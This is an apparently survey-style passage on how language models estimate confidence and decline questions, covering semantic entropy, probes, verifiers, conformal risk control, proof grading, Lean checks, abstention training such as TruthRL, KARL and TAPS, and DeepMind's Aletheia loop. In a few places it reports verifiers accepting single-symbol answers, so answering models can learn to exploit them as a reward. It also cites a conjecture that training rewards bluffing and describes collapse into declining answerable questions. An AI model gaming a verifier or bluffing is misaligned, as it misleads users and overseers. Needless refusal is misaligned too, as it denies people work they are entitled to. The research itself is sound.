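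Semantic entropy refines the idea of agreement. Two samples may differ in wording but mean the same thing, so a language model checks whether each implies the other and groups those that do. Suppose ten samples answer the question about Noether's birthplace. Six mean Erlangen, three mean Göttingen and one means Munich. Taking each group's share of the samples as its probability, the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

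The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they had ten different meanings. A program that compared only the wording could report 2.30 for the samples above, because all ten sentences might differ. Semantic entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the other four samples had named four different cities, agreement would still be 60%, but entropy would rise to 1.23. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the original method as adding up the model's probabilities for the samples in each group, rather than counting the samples. Counting is a substitute when those probabilities are unavailable.

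All methods based on sampling fail when the model repeats the same mistake. If all ten samples had been "Göttingen", where Noether spent much of her career, agreement would be 100% and entropy zero. Semantic entropy also gives one value for the whole question, so in the example "Göttingen" would get the same 0.90 as "Erlangen".

### Probes and separate verifiers

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from its hidden states, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on hidden states from many answers that they know to be right or wrong. It adds almost no computation per answer, but it needs labeled examples and access to the model's internals, which outside users don't have for most commercial models. Developers also need to refit the probe when they train the model further, although Zhang and colleagues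 found that a refitted probe held up better than the model's own signals.

*When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes an estimator that combines hidden states with written reasoning about confidence. It reached an AUROC of 0.878 on three mathematics tests. The stated confidence of commercial models scored much lower, at 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison somewhat favors the trained estimator, because one of the three tests came from the same collection as its training problems.

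A separate verifier is a second model that reads the question and the answer and gives a verdict or a score. It requires at least one more model call. It can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, as the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) documents. On the mathematics test MATH-500, a general language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. One specialized verifier accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

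Some verifiers are also easy to fool. Llama-3-70B accepted answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as correct about 80% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6% of the time. This is especially dangerous when the verifier's verdicts are also the training reward, because the answering model can learn to exploit these weaknesses. Adding more verifiers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The survey cites a finding that the votes of nine frontier models were worth only about two independent votes.

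### Attaching a guarantee to a threshold

An operator can choose a threshold by testing the system on a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers. Suppose 200 answers pass a threshold and 10 of them are wrong. The observed risk is 5%, but the true risk could be higher, since the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance. To be 95% confident that the true risk is at most 5%, the operator can accept no more than 4 errors among 200 answers. An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one needs an even stricter test, because one of them may pass by chance.

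Selective prediction with guaranteed risk is a general procedure for deciding when to abstain. The operator sets a limit on errors, then looks for the threshold that lets the system answer the most questions without exceeding that limit. Researchers also call the procedure conformal abstention when it uses conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that make few assumptions about the model.

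One version, conformal risk control, works as follows. The operator has n calibration questions and counts the number k of wrong answers that a threshold would release. The operator then picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the largest acceptable share of all questions that get a wrong answer. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case on the next question. With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 2%, the threshold may release at most 19 wrong answers. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new questions, so a particular system can do somewhat worse.

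This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, whereas risk is their share of the questions answered. If the system answers 40% of questions and 2% of all questions get a wrong answer, the risk is 5%. Limiting risk directly is harder, because raising the threshold can remove right answers and leave a larger share of errors. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses a linear loss to get around this. For a 5% limit, a wrong answer can count as +0.95, a right answer as −0.05 and an abstention as zero. The average loss is zero or less exactly when there are at least 19 right answers for every wrong one, which means a risk of 5% or less.

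Guarantees of this kind assume that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order from the same source. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) states this condition. The condition fails if an operator calibrates on textbook exercises and then uses the system on open conjectures. Answers that score 90% might be right 95% of the time on exercises and 30% of the time on conjectures, and the formula would not reveal the change. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out questions but claims no guarantee if the questions change.

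Researchers have two partial remedies. One gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, which requires some knowledge of how the two sets differ. The other keeps adjusting the threshold as results come in. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) develops a method of the second kind for questions that may change in the worst possible way. The method needs feedback on the answers, which may take an expert several days to provide for a research proof.

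If right and wrong answers get similar scores, meeting the guarantee means raising the threshold until the system answers almost nothing. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much a system must abstain to meet a given limit, whatever the distribution of questions. Small calibration sets cause a similar problem in research mathematics. With ten calibration problems, the size of a First Proof round, the left side of the formula is at least 1/11 even if the system releases no wrong answers, so no threshold could guarantee an error rate below 9%.

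### Judging proofs

Agreement between sampled answers is much less useful for proofs. If the task is to prove a given theorem, every attempt ends with the same conclusion, whether or not the argument is sound. Two correct proofs may have nothing else in common, so differences between them don't show that either is wrong, and a person or a machine has to read the argument to judge it.

Language models often give proofs too much credit. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with 48 experts who graded solutions to 272 university-level problems. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge that most closely matched the experts across fields, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed about 75%. In one proof, a step meant to show that a map leaves every rational number fixed assumed that it does. An expert gave the proof half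 marks, while all seven judges gave it full marks. The judges were generally too generous in combinatorics, but some were too harsh in complex analysis, where experts allowed proofs to leave out standard steps. The same correction to a judge's scores therefore wouldn't work in every field.

Some newer graders mark down correct proofs more often than they accept flawed ones. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna with human reviewers on 137 proofs in number theory. The models called about 12% of the flawed or incomplete proofs correct and marked down 28.4% of the correct ones. Adding structured summaries of each submission and its problems made the graders stricter but no better at telling good proofs from bad. With the summaries, they called 8% of the flawed proofs correct and marked down 35.8% of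 the correct ones, and their overall agreement with the reviewers fell slightly, from 66.2% to 63.3%.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on research-level proofs. Its benchmark contains 16 refereed solutions from First Proof's second round, all ones on which the referees agreed. Thirteen were flawed and three were correct, and the referees identified 24 distinct errors. GPT-5.5, reading each proof as a whole, found 54% of these errors. About a quarter of its objections matched none of them.

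Their own method first has the model rewrite the proof as a series of small modules, each with its assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, taking the results it depends on as given. This makes it easier to notice when a lemma is weaker than a later step requires. In a single run, the model found 66% of the errors, with about the same share of unmatched objections, and repeated runs raised this to 71%. Repeating the ordinary reading hardly helped, which suggests that the model kept missing the same errors.

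A single run missed a third or more of the errors, which is a lot, although a checker needs to find only one serious error to reject a proof. The benchmark probably makes the task look easier than it is, because it leaves out proofs on which the referees disagreed. Three correct proofs are also far too few to measure how often the method would reject good work. A larger test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

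Stricter checking can catch more flawed proofs, but it can also fail valid ones. The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs it examined, but passed only eight of eleven valid ones. Ordinary model graders repeatedly accepted some of the same invalid proofs, including one by Aletheia.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found that judging a specific proposed error is easier than judging a whole proof. With the open model gpt-oss-120b on research-level problems, AUROC was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for individual proposed errors. Their system therefore has one component search the proof for possible errors at several levels of detail, while another decides whether each is real and serious. The 0.90 doesn't account for errors that the search misses.

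They measured the full system by how many invalid proofs it could reject while losing no more than 5% of valid ones. Voting among repeated whole-proof judgments rejected 35.9% of invalid proofs. The two-part system rejected 58.0%, and 62.3% after they trained the second component. If one candidate in ten were valid, an expert would read ten proofs to find each valid one without a filter, about seven with voting, and about five with either version of the system. The researchers set each cutoff using proofs whose validity they already knew, so an operator who has to choose the cutoff in advance could lose more valid proofs.

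### What Lean settles

A proof that Lean accepts needs no grader to check its reasoning, but the file may still assume part of what it should prove. Lean lets an author mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add a statement as an axiom. Operators should search for both, which they can do automatically. In the Ramanujan Challenge, none of the Lean submissions containing either one were correct, according to reviewers, compared with 58% of the other Lean submissions.

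Assumptions can also be stated openly in the theorem. Khaitan and colleagues produced Lean files for all nine conjectures that their model settled, with no gaps and only the standard axioms. But Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, lacks many concepts in geometric analysis, so some files take geometric facts as hypotheses. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from those facts, but a mathematician still has to confirm the facts.

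A larger problem is whether the formal statement matches the intended question. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The Lean version is false if it omits the condition that the set is nonempty, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. A system could then disprove the formal version of a true theorem. The opposite mistake is to include a condition that nothing can satisfy, which makes the theorem trivially true. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of one leading system's translations into Lean differed in meaning from the original.

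A question may be misstated before anyone translates it. In Khaitan and colleagues' study, the wording of one conjecture allowed a constant to be zero, which made the equation trivial. The model correctly answered the question as written, but that answer was useless for the question mathematicians had asked. The researchers excluded this conjecture from the 87 in their main analysis, even though the answer had a valid Lean proof.

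Experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing 50 statements in Lean by hand and reviewed each one in depth. An audit by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then found mistakes in 11 of them. Browning and colleagues also note that a public collection of 3,604 formal statements has needed 511 corrections of this kind. Khaitan and colleagues used another check, in which one model translates the Lean statement back into English and a second compares it with the original. This caught two mistakes in earlier drafts, but it again relies on model judgment, which has the weaknesses described above. The advantage is that the model judges a short statement and its definitions instead of a long proof.

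A Lean proof of a carefully checked statement is the strongest signal available that an answer is right, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Browning and colleagues took their 50 statements from 207 recent papers, starting with the easiest. Many of the others use concepts that nobody has yet defined in Mathlib, so a correct proof in those areas may have no Lean version.

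## Training a model to decline

A developer can train the model itself to choose between answering and declining, instead of estimating afterwards whether an answer is right. The earliest methods for language models use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Some of these responses must be "I don't know", so the developer first has to work out which questions should get that response.

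### Labeling what a model doesn't know

The right label depends on the model as well as the question. Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced R-Tuning in 2024. In this method, the developer tests the model on training questions with known answers and labels each question according to the result. A different group, also cited as Zhang and colleagues, followed the original method closely when they tested it. Each of their training examples contained the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had gotten the question right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They then counted every "unsure" response as an abstention.

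Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a stricter test for their version. They sampled 256 responses to each question and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. A question that the model gets right once in 256 attempts counts as known, even though the model has only about a 0.4% chance of answering it correctly. Declining such a question would be better under almost any reasonable penalty for errors. Testing each question once has the opposite weakness, because a question that the model gets right half the time could receive either label.

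The labels also go out of date. They describe what the model could do when the developer tested it, and any later training can change that. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, purely for accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and the share it answered correctly rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. Labels made before that training would train the model to decline some questions that it could now answer. Relabeling is possible but takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 questions with 256 responses each require 2.56 million responses.

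R-Tuning reduces wrong answers, but it often greatly reduces right answers too. Wei and colleagues applied their version to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. On average across four sets of factual questions, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 11.3% of all questions, and right answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. R-Tuning can also make a model decline questions in unrelated tasks. The original Llama-3.1-8B got 81.7% of a set of multiple-choice science questions right. After R-Tuning with labels that Gao and colleagues made from Natural Questions, it declined 87.8% of them and got only 10.3% right.

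### Training with three rewards

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it scores the current model's attempts. Wei and colleagues' TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more than declining on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. It uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

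Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with documents, averaged over the same four question sets.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
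| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

The model trained with TruthRL gave more right answers than the untrained model, because the training still rewards right answers. Compared with training for accuracy only, TruthRL lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. That is a better result if a wrong answer is at least about a quarter as bad as a right one is good. Without documents, TruthRL still removed most of the wrong answers, but right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for Qwen.

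Mohamadi and colleagues used a method called Reinforced Hesitation to train a family of models, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. In their main experiment, they trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With no penalty, about 15% of the model's answers were wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle.

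The model with a penalty of 10 nearly ended up the same way. About 80 steps into training, it was declining 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it was declining only 10% of them but still more than 95% of the hard ones. A developer who had stopped the run early would have concluded that the penalty was too high.

A family of models also allows a cascade, in which the most cautious model tries a problem first and each model that declines passes it to a less cautious one. On difficult problems from MATH, a cascade of five models got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, using 1.58 attempts per problem on average. This is a modest improvement on the no-penalty model, which got 88.6% right on its own. Without the no-penalty model, which runs last, the cascade got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and declined 4.6%. However, the operator has to train and store every model in the family.

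Another option is not to reward declining. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model answers every question and states the probability that its answer is right. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score for the stated probability. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% gives an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, compared with 0.20 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%. The average penalty is always lowest when the stated probability matches the true one. After training, the operator can choose the probability below which the system declines.

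The reward for correctness is essential. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Brier score alone would encourage worse answers on hard questions. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and says so loses 0.21 on average, but it would lose nothing by giving a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence. The paper finds that correctness should carry more weight than the Brier score.

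Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward of this kind that gave correctness twice the weight. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The researchers used a probe to read confidence from the models' hidden states, so these runs don't show how well the models would have stated their confidence in words.

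Mohamadi and colleagues compared their Reinforced Hesitation models with an RLCR-style model on MATH. The two methods did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when there was one, especially a large one. The comparison used several Reinforced Hesitation models, each trained for a particular penalty, but only one RLCR-style model with an adjustable threshold, so RLCR's convenience may be worth some loss in score.

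### Why training can collapse into declining

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard question, gets six wrong and declines twice. TruthRL's rewards are then −1 six times and 0 twice, with an average of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage:

- for each wrong answer, (−1 + 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58
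- for each abstention, (0 + 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. That is reasonable for this question, since every answer was wrong, but the group contains no right answer to reinforce, so the model learns only to decline. It can also respond "I don't know" to any question, while it has to learn each right answer separately. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, it starts to decline others too, including some it could have learned to answer.

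Gao and colleagues describe an "abstention trap", in which a model learns to decline every question and then stops learning. They found that early in training, most groups that mixed abstentions with other responses contained no correct answers. If the model declines in all eight attempts at a question, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. In their runs with 64 questions per batch, Llama-3.1-8B's abstention rate reached 100% and the model stopped learning. Larger batches made the problem less severe but didn't remove it.

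The same reward for declining can have very different effects on different models. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for declining. When that reward was 0.5 or more, Llama-3.1-8B, which got few of the problems right, ended up declining all of them, while Qwen3-8B, which got most of them right, still declined almost none.

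Che and colleagues identified another cause, which doesn't depend on dividing by the standard deviation. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question rather than declining. The effect of the reward on the model's tendency to answer contains the factor p(1 − p). Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behavior, and the penalty's effect contains the same factor. The factor is 0.25 at p = 50%, but only about 0.001 at p = 0.1%. So as the model stops answering, the penalty that should move it back toward answering weakens along with the reward's effect.

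This collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, the model itself chooses whether to decline during training, and different questions depend on the same internal signal. Che and colleagues prove that if each question had its own independent setting, the model would learn to answer roughly the questions it should answer under the threshold formula.

The researchers tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of hard and easy factual questions. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. The model could still answer these questions, getting 94–97% right when forced to respond. In a control run that removed the effect of rewards for the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. Penalties on questions the model couldn't answer had therefore made it decline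 questions it could answer.

A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and took about 6,000 steps to start answering again. Few developers would continue a run for that long. During a collapse, the average reward rises toward zero because the model stops losing points, so the training curve appears to show improvement. Tracking coverage on questions that the model is known to answer correctly would reveal the collapse.

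Che and colleagues chose their question mixtures so that answering everything would lose points. They suggest TruthRL avoided a complete collapse because its training questions may not have met that condition. Both of Che and colleagues' models came from the Qwen2.5 family.

### Methods that try to prevent the collapse

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, sets rewards based on whether any attempt in the group is right. If one is, right answers get +1, and wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. For the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, this rule gives the same advantages as before, −0.58 for each wrong answer and +1.73 for each abstention, so it can't prevent the trap by itself.

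KARL's main protection is its training order. In the first stage, half the questions use ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. With these rewards, a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on the model. The model can therefore improve its answers before the second stage applies the new rule to every question. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions.

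| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
| TruthRL's rewards | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| KARL without the first stage | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 72% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |

KARL answered more questions correctly than a model trained with TruthRL's rewards, but its answers were slightly less reliable. The two models answered different shares of the questions, so KARL may have attempted more of the harder ones. KARL's rule doesn't account for how often the model is right. If one attempt in eight succeeds, declining earns no more than a wrong answer, so guessing earns more on average. That suits a user who can easily check answers, but not the researcher in the earlier example who needs 77% confidence in a lemma.

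UCPO, from Zeng and colleagues, compares right answers only with wrong ones. It sets the advantage for declining as a multiple of the advantage for a right answer. The multiple generally rises with the share of wrong answers and falls as the model declines more often. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the advantages are about +1.41, −0.71 and +0.59. With one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, the advantage for declining is only about +0.15. UCPO discards any group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer, so a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions can't start a collapse.

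On five mathematics tests, UCPO raised the average conditional accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 19.1% to 28.5% and that of Qwen3-8B from 75.5% to 79.6%. Neither model collapsed. But discarding groups with no right answers also removes the questions hardest for the model, where learning to decline matters most.

TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, adds 1 − 2p to the advantage for declining, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. It does not change the advantages for right and wrong answers. In the group with six wrong answers, p is zero, so the advantage for declining rises from 1.73 to 2.73. TIAR therefore strengthens the push toward declining that leads to the abstention trap.

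The gains from TIAR are small. Pan and colleagues measured abstention with an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions the model declined. TIAR beat TruthRL's rewards on 17 of 31 datasets. Each result comes from a single training run on 656 questions, so chance could account for much of the difference.

### Why the reward gives little control over coverage

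If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns r, the threshold formula from earlier gives (1 + r)/2. Raising r from −1 to 0 should therefore lower coverage gradually. Zhang and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B with r set to −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0, which correspond to thresholds of 0%, 5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%. They used three sets of factual questions.

When the reward for declining was −1, the models answered nearly every question, as expected. At −0.9, the share they answered dropped abruptly, although at that reward a model should decline only questions that it has less than a 5% chance of getting right. Raising the reward further barely changed the share, and some increases led the models to answer slightly more questions instead of fewer.

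The arithmetic of the worked group probably explains the jump. With a reward of −0.9 for declining, the gap between a wrong answer and an abstention is only 0.1, but the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion, so the advantages are still −0.58 and +1.73. Any reward above −1 gives the same advantages for that group, while a reward of −1 makes them all zero.

Che and colleagues found that the size of the penalty can stop affecting training for the same reason. If the model answers in one of eight attempts and declines in the other seven, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. When answers are this rare, training encourages the model to answer anything with more than a 50% chance of being right, even if the developer chose a penalty of 4.5 because they wanted a threshold of 82%.

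In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used rewards for declining of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, equivalent to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. They tested three models on three question sets. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the rewards. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, for example, it was 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%. In the ninth, coverage rose from 38.2% to 45.5% as the reward for declining increased.

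Mohamadi and colleagues had better control over coverage. On MATH, the share of problems their models declined rose by 34 percentage points as the penalty went from 0 to 10. They used Dr.GRPO, a version of the algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which fits the explanation above. But their task and models were also different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt and drawn at random from the same range. The share of problems it declined changed by only 8 percentage points as the penalty varied. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, scored slightly higher, which suggests that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

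Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues found an even weaker response in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, with a confidence threshold stated in each prompt and rewards that depended on it. Raising the requested threshold from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only 2.03 percentage points. Coverage fell by 2.23 points in a control version where the prompts varied but the reward didn't, so the small response gives no sign that the model learned from the threshold-dependent reward.

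One possible reason is that the reward often carries no information about the threshold. If every attempt in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. Terven and colleagues also trained on only 504 questions per run, and their results varied widely between runs. A model trained for longer might respond more strongly to the threshold.

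### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly against abstention training, saying that its advantage comes mostly from better answers and that a separate filter can decline about as well. To show this, they divide the reduction in risk into two parts. Answering ability is the net number of wrong answers that training corrects, as a share of the questions answered. Distinguishing ability is the share of declined questions that the original model would have gotten wrong.

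Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After abstention training, it declines 30 questions, including 24 that it used to get wrong. Training also corrects a net 5 of its other answers. The model now gives 70 answers with 40 − 24 − 5 = 11 errors, for a risk of 15.7%. A filter that declined the same 30 questions without changing any answers would leave 16 errors, for a risk of 22.9%. The distinguishing ability is 24/30 = 80% in both cases, so the difference in risk comes from the 5 corrected answers.

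In general, if c is coverage and r₀ is the original model's risk when it answers everything, the new risk is

r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c,

where A is answering ability and D is distinguishing ability. When two methods start from the same model and have the same coverage, any difference in risk must come from A or D.

The researchers compared TruthRL with filters on the original model, using three models and three sets of factual questions. They set each filter to the same coverage as TruthRL. When the filter used the average probability of the answer's tokens as its confidence signal, 59.47% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have gotten wrong. With semantic entropy, the share was 84.64%, compared with 84.29% for TruthRL. TruthRL still had lower risk because its answering ability averaged 5.07%, while a filter's is always zero because it doesn't change the model's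 answers.

They therefore propose TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), in which the developer first trains the model with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and then adds a confidence filter. The table gives the average risk of each abstention-trained model and of two filters at the same coverage. Both filters use a probe, one on the untrained model and one on the model trained for accuracy.

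| Compared with | Abstention training | Filter on the untrained model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward of 0 for declining | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Even a filter on the untrained model beat R-Tuning and UCPO. UCPO's changes may prevent a collapse, but in this test they didn't produce a model that declined well. TAPS had 1.5 points lower risk on average than TruthRL across all three of TruthRL's rewards, and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its advantage was 8.1 points over R-Tuning and 9.4 over UCPO.

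TAPS's advantage over TruthRL depends on one model. On Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, TAPS with a probe had 5.05 points lower risk than TruthRL. On the other two models, its average risk was 0.30 points higher. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, the overall advantage was only 0.17 points. TAPS is therefore about as good as TruthRL at a given coverage, and its main advantage is that the operator can change the coverage by moving a threshold. Adding a filter to a TruthRL model gives only part of this control, because the filter can decline more questions but can't recover answers the model never gave.

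Terven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate selector to predict whether its answers were right. On TriviaQA, the selector had an average coverage of 30.9% and a risk of 14.5%, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a filter based on P(True). Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% cut the selector's coverage from about 41% to 21%. None of their reinforcement learning runs gave a reliable improvement.

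The selector did much worse on questions from another source. When Terven and colleagues applied it to Natural Questions without refitting, 43.0% of the answers it released were wrong, and it scored lower than a system that declined everything. Their automatic grader rejected some correct answers, but correcting the cases a person had reviewed didn't raise the score above zero.

The evidence for TAPS comes from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested on short factual questions. A probe needs graded answers, which are easy to get for trivia but scarce for research proofs. Nobody has shown that the result holds for long proofs, where the model, while working, might notice a gap that a later check would miss. For now, though, a developer who wants to justify abstention training should compare it with an equally accurate model combined with a good filter, rather than with the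 untrained model.

### What ordinary reasoning training does to declining

The first stage of TAPS is the kind of training that most reasoning models already receive, and it makes models less likely to decline. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B purely for accuracy, the share of Natural Questions that it declined fell from 32.5% to zero. Right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but wrong answers rose further, from 44.5% to 63.0%. Wei and colleagues also saw the share of declined questions fall almost to zero early in their accuracy-only runs.

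Two studies from 2025 had already pointed to the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues state in the subtitle of *AbstentionBench*, their benchmark for declining, that reasoning models "fail on unanswerable questions". Mohamadi and colleagues cite it among several studies that found reinforcement learning for right answers can make models worse at declining. Che and colleagues cite *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, by Song, Shi and Zhao, for a similar loss of refusals.

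AbstentionBench covers six situations, including unknown answers, false premises, outdated information and problems missing essential information. Many of its questions have no correct answer, so a model needs to recognize defects in the question as well as its own limits. Pan and colleagues used the benchmark to test three leading models from late 2025. Among the mathematical word problems, GPT-5.2 declined 67.9% of those with missing information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each declined 62.3%. None of the models declined a problem that had an answer, so their only errors in deciding whether to answer were attempts at unanswerable problems.

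The results varied more on questions about information that might have changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 73.2% of those it should have, GPT-5.2 declined 35.7% and Gemini 3 declined 19.6%. A language model graded all these responses. It had agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time when it was tested for the benchmark, so small differences between the models mean little, but the gap between 73% and 20% is too large to dismiss.

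A model that has been trained in a way that stops it from declining may still carry information about which of its answers are wrong. A refitted probe can detect that information, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, confidence signals based on the model's outputs often became much worse for Llama-3.1-8B. Developers should therefore measure the confidence signals again after such training before relying on an old threshold.

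Once a model has stopped declining questions, it can be hard to restore that behavior with more reinforcement learning. In one version of KARL, Gao and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards in the first stage. By the end of that stage the model never declined, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward, and the finished model still answered every question. Rewarding the model for declining on some first-stage questions avoided this. A developer who receives a model that no longer declines could first fine-tune it on examples of declining, or leave it unchanged and use a filter.

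## Adding a checking step that withholds answers

The filters described so far check each answer once, then release or withhold it. A system can instead send a rejected answer back for repair and decline only if the repairs keep failing, as Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia does. Aletheia is a good example to study because its developers have published detailed accounts of its mistakes as well as its successes.

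### How Aletheia's loop works

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe an agent with three parts, a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Each part makes its own series of calls to a Gemini model. The loop runs as follows:

1. The generator proposes a solution.
2. The verifier judges it. If the verifier approves, Aletheia returns the solution.
3. If the verifier objects, the reviser repairs the solution and the verifier judges the new version.
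4. If the attempts reach a preset limit and the verifier still hasn't approved a solution, Aletheia declines.

The design is based on the observation that a model that overlooks a flaw while working on a proof can often recognize it later, when a well-designed prompt shows it the final proof without the reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues offer two guesses about why. One is that training rewards the model for guessing or bluffing, which fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues about right-or-wrong grading. The other is that a long chain of reasoning misleadingly supports its own conclusion, so several pages arguing for a false lemma make it look more probable than it is.

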